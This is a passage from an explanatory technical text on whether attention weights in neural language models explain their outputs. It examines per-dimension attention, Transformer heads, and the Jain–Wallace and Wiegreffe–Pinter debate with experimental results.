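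In their 2018 paper, Choi and colleagues plotted the weights of the trained dimensions. The heatmap averaged over all dimensions resembles those of conventional models, though they found it more sharply focused. Another plot shows how much weight each of the first 50 dimensions gave each source word, on average, over the whole translation. These averages are sparse and differ from word to word. They would be fairly even if every dimension simply moved from source word to source word along with the translation, so at least some of the 50 dimensions must stay on particular words for much of the sentence. The sharp heatmap suggests that many other dimensions follow the word alignment, because a source word can have an averaged weight of 0.9, for example, only if at least 80% of the dimensions give it more than half of their weight.

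The claim about roles rests on a third picture, which shows the full heatmaps of six dimensions for one sentence about an American election. Choi and colleagues describe them as follows:

| Dimension | Source words with large weights | Their description |
|---|---|---|
| a | a, the | articles |
| b | to, of | prepositions |
| c | strategy, election, Obama | nouns |
| d | the word being translated | alignment |
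| e | Republican, re- | adjectives |
| f | Republican, strategy, election, Obama | politics |

The heatmaps for "nouns" and "politics" differ by a single word. All the highlighted nouns in this sentence have to do with politics, so the sentence can't show whether dimension c responds to nouns and dimension f to politics, or whether both respond to something else these words share. A sentence about cooking would separate nouns from politics. The "adjectives" include "re-", a fragment of a longer word.

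The selection is a bigger problem. Choi and colleagues chose six of the 2,000 dimensions, or 0.3%, and do not explain how. If every dimension favoured two random tokens in a sentence of 20, there would be 190 possible pairs, and about ten of the 2,000 dimensions would favour exactly "a" and "the" by chance. If each dimension favoured three tokens, one or two dimensions would favour any given set of three. The weights of a trained network are not random, and Choi and colleagues say that they saw the same patterns in other examples. But they report no figures over many sentences, such as the share of the weight in dimension a that falls on articles in the whole test set.

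Even a reliable pattern of this kind would only show where the weight goes. In dimension a, "the" contributes its weight multiplied by the value of its hidden state, and this value could be close to zero. The value could also encode something other than the article, for example that a noun is about to follow. To find out, one would have to change the model, for example by replacing the weights in dimension a with equal ones, translating a few thousand sentences again, and checking whether the German articles get worse while the rest stays the same. Choi and colleagues did not do this.

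### Changing the coordinates

Per-dimension attention changes the meaning of dimensions in one way, by giving each dimension a role in the computation that it does not have under per-token attention. No experiment is needed to establish this difference.

Let M be an invertible matrix, and replace every hidden state hⱼ with Mhⱼ. This changes the coordinates in which the network writes down its information. With one weight per token, the attention output becomes

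α₁Mh₁ + … + αₙMhₙ = M(α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ) = Mc

so the output is the old one in the new coordinates. If the scoring network and the next layer begin by multiplying with the inverse of M, the scores and everything after the attention output stay the same. The two networks produce identical translations and identical heatmaps, although dimension 17 of one may be a mixture of all 2,000 dimensions of the other. As far as per-token attention is concerned, it makes no sense to ask what dimension 17 means.

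Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* for the vectors that represent words at the input of a network. They say that the space of these vectors has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture singles out the coordinate axes from other directions. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a purely linear layer, where the next layer can reverse any rotation.

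With a weight for each dimension, the argument fails. For the output to be Mc again, weighting the dimensions and then applying M must give the same result as applying M and then weighting. Consider an entry m of M that mixes dimension s into dimension r. Weighting first multiplies it by αⱼˢ, and weighting afterwards multiplies it by αⱼʳ. The results agree only if the two weights are equal or m is zero. If the weights differ between dimensions, as they are meant to, every entry off the diagonal of M has to be zero. What remains is to multiply each coordinate by a number of its own. (One can also renumber the dimensions, provided that the weights are renumbered with them.)

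The two hidden states from before show the problem if we write each vector (x, y) as its sum and difference, (x + y, x − y). Then h₁ = (4, 0) becomes (4, 4) and h₂ = (0, 6) becomes (6, −6). Equal per-token weights give (5, −1), which is (2, 3) in the new coordinates. But taking the first coordinate from h₁ and the second from h₂ gives (4, −6), which translates back to (−1, 5) instead of (4, 6). In the new coordinates, (4, 6) would be (10, −2), which no choice of weights can reach because the first coordinate must lie between 4 and 6. The outputs per-dimension attention can produce therefore depend on the coordinates the model learns, and there is a reason training would favor some coordinates over others.

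The two translation models differ less than this suggests. Both use a recurrent encoder that applies functions to each coordinate separately, so the coordinates are not fully interchangeable even without per-dimension attention. Per-dimension attention is a further reason the axes matter.

People may not be able to interpret the axes even if the axes have a special role in the network's computation. Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis only encourages features to line up with the axes, and that features often don't. They trained small networks on artificial data and found that a network can store more features than it has dimensions if few of the features occur at the same time. The features then can't each have their own axis, and a single dimension responds to several unrelated features. In language models, too, a feature is often a direction that combines many dimensions.

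Some experimental evidence suggests that operations on single coordinates pull representations towards the axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, using activation functions that act along a chosen set of directions instead of the usual axes. After training, the internal vectors clustered around the chosen directions and not the usual axes. They had clustered around neither before training, so the activation functions caused the alignment. Bird studied activation functions in image networks, though, and attention weights might have a weaker effect or none. Bird also cautions that clustering over a whole dataset suggests, but does not establish, that single directions stand for single concepts. It is therefore plausible that some of the 2,000 dimensions in the translation model have a describable role, but six heatmaps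 of one sentence only give a reason to look for it.

### Words with several meanings

A group at the University of Technology Sydney and the University of Washington proposed the same kind of attention for classifying sentences, and also justified it by words with several meanings. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *DiSAN*, describe a network that turns a sentence into a single vector using only attention. It replaces the vector in the additive score with a matrix W, as Choi and colleagues did:

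f(xᵢ, q) = Wᵀσ(W₁xᵢ + W₂q + b₁) + b

Here σ is an activation function, b₁ and b are learned vectors, and the result has one score for each dimension of the token's vector xᵢ. Shen and colleagues call these scores feature-wise, using "feature" to mean a dimension. Softmax again normalizes the scores across tokens, separately for each dimension.

DiSAN uses this attention twice. First, every token attends to the other tokens, with the vector of the attending token as the query. One copy of this block allows attention only to earlier tokens and another only to later ones, which tells the network about word order. A final step then compresses all the resulting vectors into one. This step has no query, and the score depends on the token's vector alone:

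f(xᵢ) = Wᵀσ(W₁xᵢ + b₁) + b

Shen and colleagues argue that a single score computed from a word's input vector cannot distinguish the word's meanings in different contexts, while a score for each dimension can select the dimensions that fit the context. The argument works for attention between tokens. For example, if some dimensions of "glass" describe a material and others describe a container, the scores can be higher for the material dimensions when the query is "bottle" and for the container dimensions when it is "tea".

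It works less well for the final step. If the network applies this step directly to the words' input vectors, "glass" has the same scores in every sentence. Its weights can still vary, because they also depend on the other words' scores in each dimension, but the ratio between the weights of "glass" and "big" in a given dimension is fixed. The computation therefore doesn't determine which kind of glass is meant.

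This matters for interpreting the ablation experiments, in which Shen and colleagues replaced parts of the network to measure how much each contributed. The main task, on a standard dataset called SNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They repeated the comparison on film reviews with five grades of sentiment.

| Model | SNLI accuracy | Film review accuracy |
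|---|---|---|
| Input vectors, one weight per word | 79.81% | 47.47% |
| Input vectors, one weight per dimension | 83.12% | 48.87% |
| Eight heads, then the per-dimension final step | 84.17% | 49.14% |
| Recurrent network, then the per-dimension final step | 84.98% | 49.95% |
| DiSAN without word order | 84.66% | 49.41% |
| DiSAN | 85.62% | 51.72% |

Replacing each word's single weight with one weight per dimension raised accuracy on SNLI by 3.3 points, the clearest measurement of the effect in either paper. The model tested gives a word the same scores in every sentence, so selecting the right meaning probably doesn't explain most of the gain. A simpler explanation is that the sentence vector can now take each dimension from whichever word has useful information there, as in the example that reaches (4, 6).

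Shen and colleagues also note that DiSAN beats the model with eight heads by 1.45 points. About two thirds of this lead, 0.96 points, disappears when they remove information about word order from DiSAN. The remaining half a point is about 48 of the 9,824 test pairs, and the equivalent lead on the film reviews is about six of 2,210 sentences. This remaining lead still counts slightly in DiSAN's favor, because the model with eight heads had information about word order and the reduced DiSAN did not.

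To show that the scores capture meaning, Shen and colleagues drew the scores of "glass" in "The glass bottle is big" and in "A man is pouring a glass of tea", and those of "close" in a sentence about a restaurant closing and in one about a biker close to a fountain. The two patterns in each pair are very different, which they attribute to the different meanings. But the vectors that reach the final step already contain context, so the scores of "glass" would differ between almost any two sentences. Shen and colleagues don't compare two sentences that use the word in the same sense, such as one about a glass of tea and one about a glass of milk. The pictures would be evidence about meaning only if those patterns were clearly more alike than the patterns for different senses.

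To show the attention between tokens, they averaged the scores over the dimensions, as Choi and colleagues did. This produced familiar heatmaps in which nouns and verbs have large weights and words like "is" have small ones. The heatmaps don't show how the scores differ between dimensions, which is the information this method adds.

### Heads as blocks of dimensions

The Transformer, which appeared in the same year as DiSAN, also has several weights per token, one for each head. If the value vectors have D dimensions in total and there are H heads, each head applies one weight per token to its own block of D/H dimensions, as *Hydra Attention* (2022) describes for image models. This is per-token attention when there is one head and per-dimension attention when there are as many heads as dimensions. The original Transformer lies between these extremes, with eight heads of 64 dimensions each.

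In the example with h₁ = (4, 0) and h₂ = (0, 6), two heads that each handle one coordinate can produce (4, 6). Averaging their heatmaps gives 0.5 and 0.5 again, so a heatmap averaged over a layer's heads can hide the same differences as one averaged over dimensions.

The change-of-coordinates argument also applies within a single head. All 64 dimensions of a head share the same weights, so an invertible matrix that mixes only those dimensions leaves the result unchanged, as long as the next step reverses it. The next step can do this because the layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by a learned matrix, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains. A matrix that mixes dimensions of different heads does not have this property. A whole head therefore has its own role in the attention computation, but a single dimension inside it does not. This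 gives researchers a reason to ask what a head does, though again the answer may not be simple.

Sharing attention weights among dimensions can work better than giving each dimension its own. *Point Transformer V2* (Wu, Lao and colleagues, 2022) reports this for a task outside language, labelling the points in three-dimensional scans of rooms. An earlier model had one weight per dimension. The new model divides the dimensions into groups of eight that share a weight, a method that includes one weight per dimension and one weight for all dimensions as special cases. With a simpler scoring network for the groups, the overlap between predicted and correct regions rose from 72.3% to 73.0%, while the number of parameters fell from 11.4 to 9.8 million. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker result with one weight per dimension to overfitting, since the scoring network grows quickly with the number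 of dimensions. Grouped weights also did better than ordinary heads in a separate comparison, by 75.0% to 73.9%, so part of the advantage comes from how the model computes the weights and not from their number.

Memory is the other obstacle. When every token attends to every other, a sentence of n tokens needs n² weights per head, and per-dimension attention needs n² for each dimension. *Tensorized Self-Attention* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to DiSAN, reports that DiSAN's attention used 6,682 megabytes on batches of 64 sentences with 64 tokens each, compared with 466 for eight heads. The paper's new version needs 558. It adds a single score for each pair of tokens to a score for each dimension that depends only on the token receiving attention. This keeps the computation small, but the differences between a token's scores across dimensions are then the same for every query.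 The sense selected for "glass" could no longer depend on whether the query is "bottle" or "tea", except through context that the vector for "glass" already contains. Accuracy on SNLI nevertheless rose from 85.6% to 86.3%, which is further evidence that selecting meanings is not the main benefit.

Zhai, Talbott and colleagues (2021), in *An Attention Free Transformer*, used one head per dimension, the maximum, and avoided the memory problem by never computing the weights explicitly. The score of a token in dimension d is the corresponding number in its key plus a learned number for the pair of positions. The query only scales the result afterwards. Their 24-layer model needed 1.154 bits per character on a standard test of predicting text character by character, slightly worse than the 1.130 of an ordinary Transformer with four heads, but it did better at predicting images. Some recurrent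 models also have a separate attention map for each dimension. *Linear Attention for Efficient Bidirectional Sequence Modeling* (2025) obtains these maps by replacing a single rate of forgetting with a vector of rates.

Per-dimension weights add little once a model has several heads. Chen, Ling and Zhu compared per-dimension and per-token attention on SNLI with one to nine heads, each of which reads the complete hidden state in their model. The best results on the development set were 86.8% with per-dimension weights and 86.4% with per-token weights. For translation, Shen and colleagues put their more efficient per-dimension attention into the encoder of a Transformer and translated from English to German. Average BLEU rose from 23.64 to 24.09 over six runs in one training setup. With longer training, it rose from 26.98 to 27.21 over three runs, a difference that could be due to chance (p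 = 0.08). These gains also include the effect of the masks for word order. Both are smaller than the gain of 1.1 BLEU that Choi and colleagues found for German at beam width 12, in a model that otherwise had only a single weight per word.

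## Text classifiers that give the same answer under different attention weights

The dispute over attention as explanation began with models that read a text and choose a label, a simpler task than translation. These models have one attention weight per token. Jain and Wallace found that they could often replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting some of the experiments and disputing what the others meant.

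Jain and Wallace open with a film review that contains the words "what a waste of time". Their classifier gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and "waste" stands out in the attention heatmap. They then keep the network and its hidden states fixed and move the attention weight to other words, so that "was" stands out instead. The probability stays at 0.01. A reader who saw only the second heatmap would conclude that "was" made the classifier call the review negative.

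The classifier is a bidirectional LSTM with attention. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that learns what to keep and discard as it processes a text. "Bidirectional" means that it processes the text in both directions, like the encoder of Bahdanau and colleagues. The output layer receives only the attention output.

Jain and Wallace trained such models to judge film reviews, tell posts about hockey from posts about baseball, sort news and tweets, and recognise diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries. They also included question answering and inference between two sentences, using the vector for the question or the second sentence as the query. For comparison, they trained a simple averaging encoder, which transforms each word's input vector separately, so its hidden states contain nothing about neighbouring words. It still combines those states with learned attention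 weights.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs.

### Ranking words by weight and by gradient

To test the first expectation, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one by gradient and one by the effect of deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. Without ties, a τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs.

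The table gives average values of τ. A range covers the averages for the different classes.

| Task | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, deletion | Averaging encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Business or world news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
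| Questions about CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The averaging encoder does much better in every row. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder does worse because its hidden states mix information from many words.

Kendall's τ may exaggerate the disagreement, however. An IMDB review has 179 tokens on average, which makes 15,931 pairs. Only 880 of these (6%) involve any of the five tokens with the largest weights, the ones a reader of the heatmap would notice. The other 94% compare tokens with smaller weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem but replied that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion. Those two measures agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. This reply isn't conclusive, because gradients and deletion both measure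 effects on the output and so could share a real order among the unimportant words that the attention weights lack.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, used Pearson's correlation instead, which compares the sizes of the numbers and so depends mostly on the large ones. In their LSTM classifiers, attention weights and gradients correlated at 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found a τ of about 0.1. The two groups trained separate models and may have computed the gradients differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the disagreement between attention and gradients concerns words with small weights. The two measures still disagreed when the task was to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, with a Pearson's correlation of only 0.19.

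Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the original paper convincing, but others later contested it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes work by Neely and others, who found little correlation among a range of methods for scoring the importance of inputs. They object that agreement with another method is a good test only if that other method is itself nearly right.

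### Shuffling the weights

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, reassigned the attention weights to words at random, and recomputed the output. They did this 100 times for each text and took the median change. As with deletion, they measured the change by the total variation distance between the old class probabilities p and the new ones q:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

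With two classes, this distance is the change in the probability of either class. If the probability of "positive" rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the probability of "negative" falls by the same amount, and the distance is ½(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01. For the "waste" review, the median change was 0.006.

Every dataset had texts in which one word had a large weight and shuffling the weights still made little difference to the output. The summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception, since shuffling changed their outputs considerably. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the questions about CNN news also resisted shuffling.

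They also asked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. They trained the same LSTM with the attention weights fixed at equal values and compared its F1 score with that of the ordinary model. (F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the texts labelled positive really are positive, and how many of the positive texts the model finds.)

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
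|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the last two datasets could not settle the question, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped both and kept SST as a borderline case. One of the dropped datasets, 20 Newsgroups, had also produced the lowest τ values.

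But a task that can be solved without attention may still produce a model that relies on it. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested both whether the task needs learned attention weights and whether the trained model relies on them. On IMDB, a model trained with equal weights was only 0.8 percentage points less accurate than one with learned weights, at 90.7%. Making the learned weights equal after training lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, and shuffling them lowered it by 5.1 points. The IMDB model therefore depended on attention to some extent, although it could have learned to do without it. On AG News, the corresponding losses were 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 points, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection holds there for the trained model as well.

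### Searching for the most different weights

A random shuffle finds only some of the weightings that leave the output alone. Jain and Wallace also searched for them directly. They called the results adversarial attention weights, and they measured how far these were from the original weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two sets of weights α and β with the average m = ½(α + β), it is

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α‖m) + ½ KL(β‖m), where KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

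The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.693), when they fall on entirely different words. With two words, changing the weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) gives a divergence of 0.368.

For each text, the search adjusted the weights to make this divergence as large as possible, with a heavy penalty if the output moved by more than 0.01 in total variation distance. For question answering the limit was 0.05, because small changes add up over the many possible answers. The search came close to the maximum divergence for many texts, and having most of the weight on a single word made only a small difference.

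In one question-answering example, the model reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and has to answer where Sandra is. The learned weights favour the "garden" in Sandra's sentence. The search moved the weight to John's sentence, and the output changed by 0.003. The answer is right both times, but the second heatmap would suggest the model had confused Sandra with John.

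Summaries showing that the patient had diabetes were again the exception. For these, the search found only weights fairly similar to the original ones, but it found very different weights for patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are nearly certain signs of the disease, and that the predicted probability of diabetes drops if these words do not get enough weight.

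### One number per token

Both the general result and the exception follow from how the classifier uses the attention output. With two classes, the output layer multiplies the attention output c by a learned vector θ and turns the result into a probability with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Since c is a weighted sum of hidden states, we can move θ inside the sum:

θ · c = α₁(θ · h₁) + … + αₙ(θ · hₙ) = α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ

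The probability depends only on the weighted average of the numbers sₜ = θ · hₜ, one for each hidden state hₜ. We can call sₜ the token value of hₜ, though it is unrelated to the value vectors in a Transformer.

Suppose a text has three tokens with values 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Any weighted average of these values lies between 1.9 and 2.1, so every weighting gives a probability between 0.87 and 0.89.

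| Weights | Average token value | Probability | Divergence from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.693 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.9 | 0.870 | 0.693 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2.1 | 0.891 | 0.693 |

The second row differs from the first as much as possible, yet the output is identical. This would also be true if the token values were −1, 2 and 5. Randomly shuffling concentrated weights preserves the output only if the token values are similar, but a deliberate search for different weights that preserve it needs only enough tokens. The weights of n tokens have n − 1 degrees of freedom, because they sum to 1, and keeping the output fixed removes one more. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, which leaves 177 degrees of freedom. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly say that with 179 numbers feeding into one, it is no surprise that Jain and Wallace found what they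 were looking for.

The diabetes exception fits the same formula. In an invented example, the word "insulin" has a token value of 6 and every other word has −2. If "insulin" has a weight of 0.9, the weighted average is 5.2 and the probability is 0.995. To keep the probability within 0.01 of this, the weight on "insulin" has to stay above about 0.77, because no other word has a high token value. In a summary without any such word, all token values are near −2, so changing the weights barely changes the probability.

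Mohankumar and colleagues examined the hidden states to find out why words with meanings as different as "waste" and "was" have similar token values in an ordinary review. They measured conicity, which is the average cosine of the angle between each hidden state and the text's average hidden state. It is 1 if all the hidden states point the same way. For their LSTMs, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions.

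A cosine of 0.69 still corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, so token values can differ considerably, and conicity alone doesn't show that similar hidden states are why the outputs barely depend on the weights. Mohankumar and colleagues provide better evidence by training a second LSTM with a penalty on conicity. On IMDB, the penalty reduced conicity to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights changed this model's outputs much more than the ordinary LSTM's. The correlation between weights and gradients also rose, from 0.80 to 0.89 on IMDB and from 0.72 to 0.96 on 20 Newsgroups. The weights therefore become more informative when the hidden states of different words are less similar, as the averaging encoder's good results would suggest.

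### Weights as part of a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection is that the network computes attention weights from the text, using components trained together with the output layer, so the weights are not free parameters. Jain and Wallace bypassed those components and wrote in new weights by hand, separately for each text. They did not show that any trained model would produce those weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter do not consider the second heatmap of the "waste" review an equally good explanation.

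Jain and Wallace had allowed that the attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce their weights. Their experiment still measures how strongly the trained output layer responds to a change in the weights, but the objection weakens the inference from that result to the claim that the two heatmaps are equally valid. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds the same concern into a definition of faithfulness. Input importance scores must predict the effects of interventions on the model, and the interventions must produce states the model was trained for. Weights set by hand would fail the second condition unless training had included them.

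Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention weights vary without an adversary by training the same model eight times with different random seeds, which determine its initial parameters. The weights stayed similar on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less remarkable. This variation can also count against attention as an explanation, because if equally good models weight different words, a heatmap may correctly describe one training run but show little about which words the task requires.

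They then trained adversaries as whole models. An adversary had to imitate the predictions of an ordinary model while producing different attention weights, and it had to do so with a single set of parameters for all texts. For each text, its training loss was

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ‖α_b)

where a is the adversary, b the ordinary model, ŷ a prediction, and λ the reward for divergence.

| Dataset | λ | Divergence of weights (JSD) | Change in output (TVD) | F1 |
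|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| IMDB | 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
| IMDB | 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
| Diabetes | 0.005 | 0.693 | 0.067 | 0.645 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easy it is to manipulate the weights. For the same change in output, a trained adversarial model can't move the weights as far as a separate search for each text can. In one IMDB review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the separate search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the adversarial model kept weights above 0.1 on several words.

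They also concede that most of their curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. The IMDB results are strong evidence for it, since an adversary with a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.693, classifies reviews as well as the ordinary model does. For diabetes, a comparable divergence lowers F1 from 0.779 to 0.690. On SST, divergence increased with almost no loss in performance. The objection that weights belong to a trained model was correct, but addressing it did not eliminate the original finding.

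### Giving the weights to a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested whether the weights contain useful information outside the model that produced them. They built a simple network that processes each word without access to its neighbours and combines the results using attention weights. They trained it with equal weights, weights it learned itself, weights taken from the LSTM, and weights taken from an adversary trained at λ = 0.001. The table shows its F1 scores.

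| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On IMDB, the score is 0.905 with the LSTM's weights and 0.700 with the adversary's, which is worse than with equal weights. The LSTM's weights clearly pick out words that help classify a text. Anemia is the exception, since the adversary's weights work as well there as the LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the many positive examples in the data and to a few telling words that an adversary can hardly avoid. They note that the adversary's weights diverged less from the LSTM's on Anemia (about 0.58) than on the other datasets (more than 0.61), but this difference seems too small to explain the whole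 exception.

The test is evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are faithful. A weight on "waste" helps the simple network because "waste" is a negative word, whether or not the LSTM relied on that position more than on others. Likewise, the adversary's weights could correctly show which positions the adversary relies on. Its hidden state at "was" may encode the sentiment of the whole review, but the simple network has only the word "was" at that position and can do little with it. The simple network also gets some context through the weights, because the LSTM processed the whole text before computing them. For example, the LSTM could give "good" a small weight after "not", which would pass on information that the word alone does not contain.

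### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Jain and Wallace argued that the words "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the classifier's prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

An attention heatmap can correctly explain an output even when other weights would produce the same output. Suppose a review calls a film "dull" and "boring", both words have strongly negative token values, and all the other words are neutral. The output would be the same with all the weight on either word. If the model puts its weight on "dull", the heatmap correctly shows that the negative classification came from that word.

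In the example with token values of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the heatmap is equally correct about which hidden state the model used. But a reader will wrongly take a dark cell to mean that this word pushed the output somewhere the other words would not have. The two cases can produce the same heatmap, and only the token values, which the heatmap does not show, distinguish them.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that an explanation need not be unique if it only has to be plausible, and that people should be asked to judge it, which Jain and Wallace did not do. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the demand for uniqueness if the explanation is supposed to reveal how the model gets from inputs to outputs. In that case, we can't understand a model by looking at its attention if it can produce the same prediction with very different weights. They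 say that their own adversaries should make anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention weights cautious. Jain and Wallace accepted that several explanations may exist, but thought that a model should then highlight all of them.

Jain and Wiegreffe, who each led one of the two papers, later presented the dispute together in a talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). Jain's side agrees that researchers should study the attention model rather than a single heatmap, but asks why they then show heatmaps of a handful of examples. It also agrees that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asks whether attention shows which one the model used.

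### Translation and Transformers

Neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter tested translation or Transformers in their 2019 papers. Jain and Wallace left translation to later work and thought people more often want explanations of classifiers. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only LSTMs that choose between two classes. Vashishth and colleagues covered some of what they left out by shuffling the attention weights in more kinds of model.

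| Task | Score with learned weights | Loss from shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7% | 5.1 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 75.7% | 41.0 |
| Questions about CNN news | 63.4% | 54.8 |
| English-German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 BLEU | 29.7 |

They conclude that attention explains the output in translation and in tasks with two texts, but not when a model classifies a single text. In single-text classification, they argue, attention is merely a gate, because each score depends only on the token's own hidden state and controls how much of that token gets through. This description is correct, but it doesn't explain why the weights matter so little, since a gate that blocked most tokens would still determine what the model uses. A better explanation is that the token values are similar to one another.

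The large losses also have a simpler cause in the inference task. In the model that Vashishth and colleagues used, the classifier receives a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence affects the result only through the attention weights. Without meaningful weights, the classifier has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other with no information about the second. Accuracy falls to 34.7%, about what guessing among three classes would achieve. This shows that the weights carry information the classifier needs, but not that the words with the largest weights are the reason for the answer.

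Jain and Wallace's results support this distinction. The correlation they found between weights and gradients is about the same for SNLI as for IMDB, although shuffling the weights is harmless on one dataset and very harmful on the other. For the story about Sandra, they also found very different weights that preserved the answer, even though random shuffling lowers the score by more than 60 points on that type of task. So most random changes can ruin the output while a few well-chosen ones leave it intact.

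Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers of Transformers. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. Shuffling the weights in a Transformer disturbs its hidden states, not just one final average. The experiment does not rule out that different weights could give the same result in a Transformer, and one can prove that they sometimes do for a single head.

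### The dispute after 2019

Bibal and colleagues sort the later work into six groups. Some researchers added evidence against attention as an explanation, for example by deleting the words it marks as important. Others looked for reasons why it might fail, compared tasks, criticised the evaluation methods, asked people to judge heatmaps, or tried to make attention more explanatory. Tutek and Šnajder, who looked for causes, found that all the words in a text had roughly the same influence on an LSTM's prediction, which fits the account based on token values.

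Bibal and colleagues found that most papers test only one or two tasks and use different architectures and input vectors, so their results are hard to compare. How to evaluate faithfulness remained an open question. They consider training attention to match the words that people highlight a promising remedy, and it often improves accuracy too. Like guided alignment in translation, this training makes heatmaps more plausible, but the resulting match with human highlights is not evidence of faithfulness. Bibal and colleagues also report that making the weights sparse, a popular way to make heatmaps easier to read, tends to lower the weights' agreement with other measures of importance.

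By the end of 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation, depending on the dataset and the model. They also agreed that attention was "no longer very useful" for explaining individual outputs, because researchers had moved on to large language models and harder tasks. But they still considered attention important for understanding how Transformers work in general.

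Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, observe that researchers who study the internal mechanisms of language models still publish attention maps, but more often check them by intervening in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. When researchers removed these heads from small models, the models became worse at learning from context. This is evidence for a global explanation of what the heads do, but not for a local explanation of a particular prediction.

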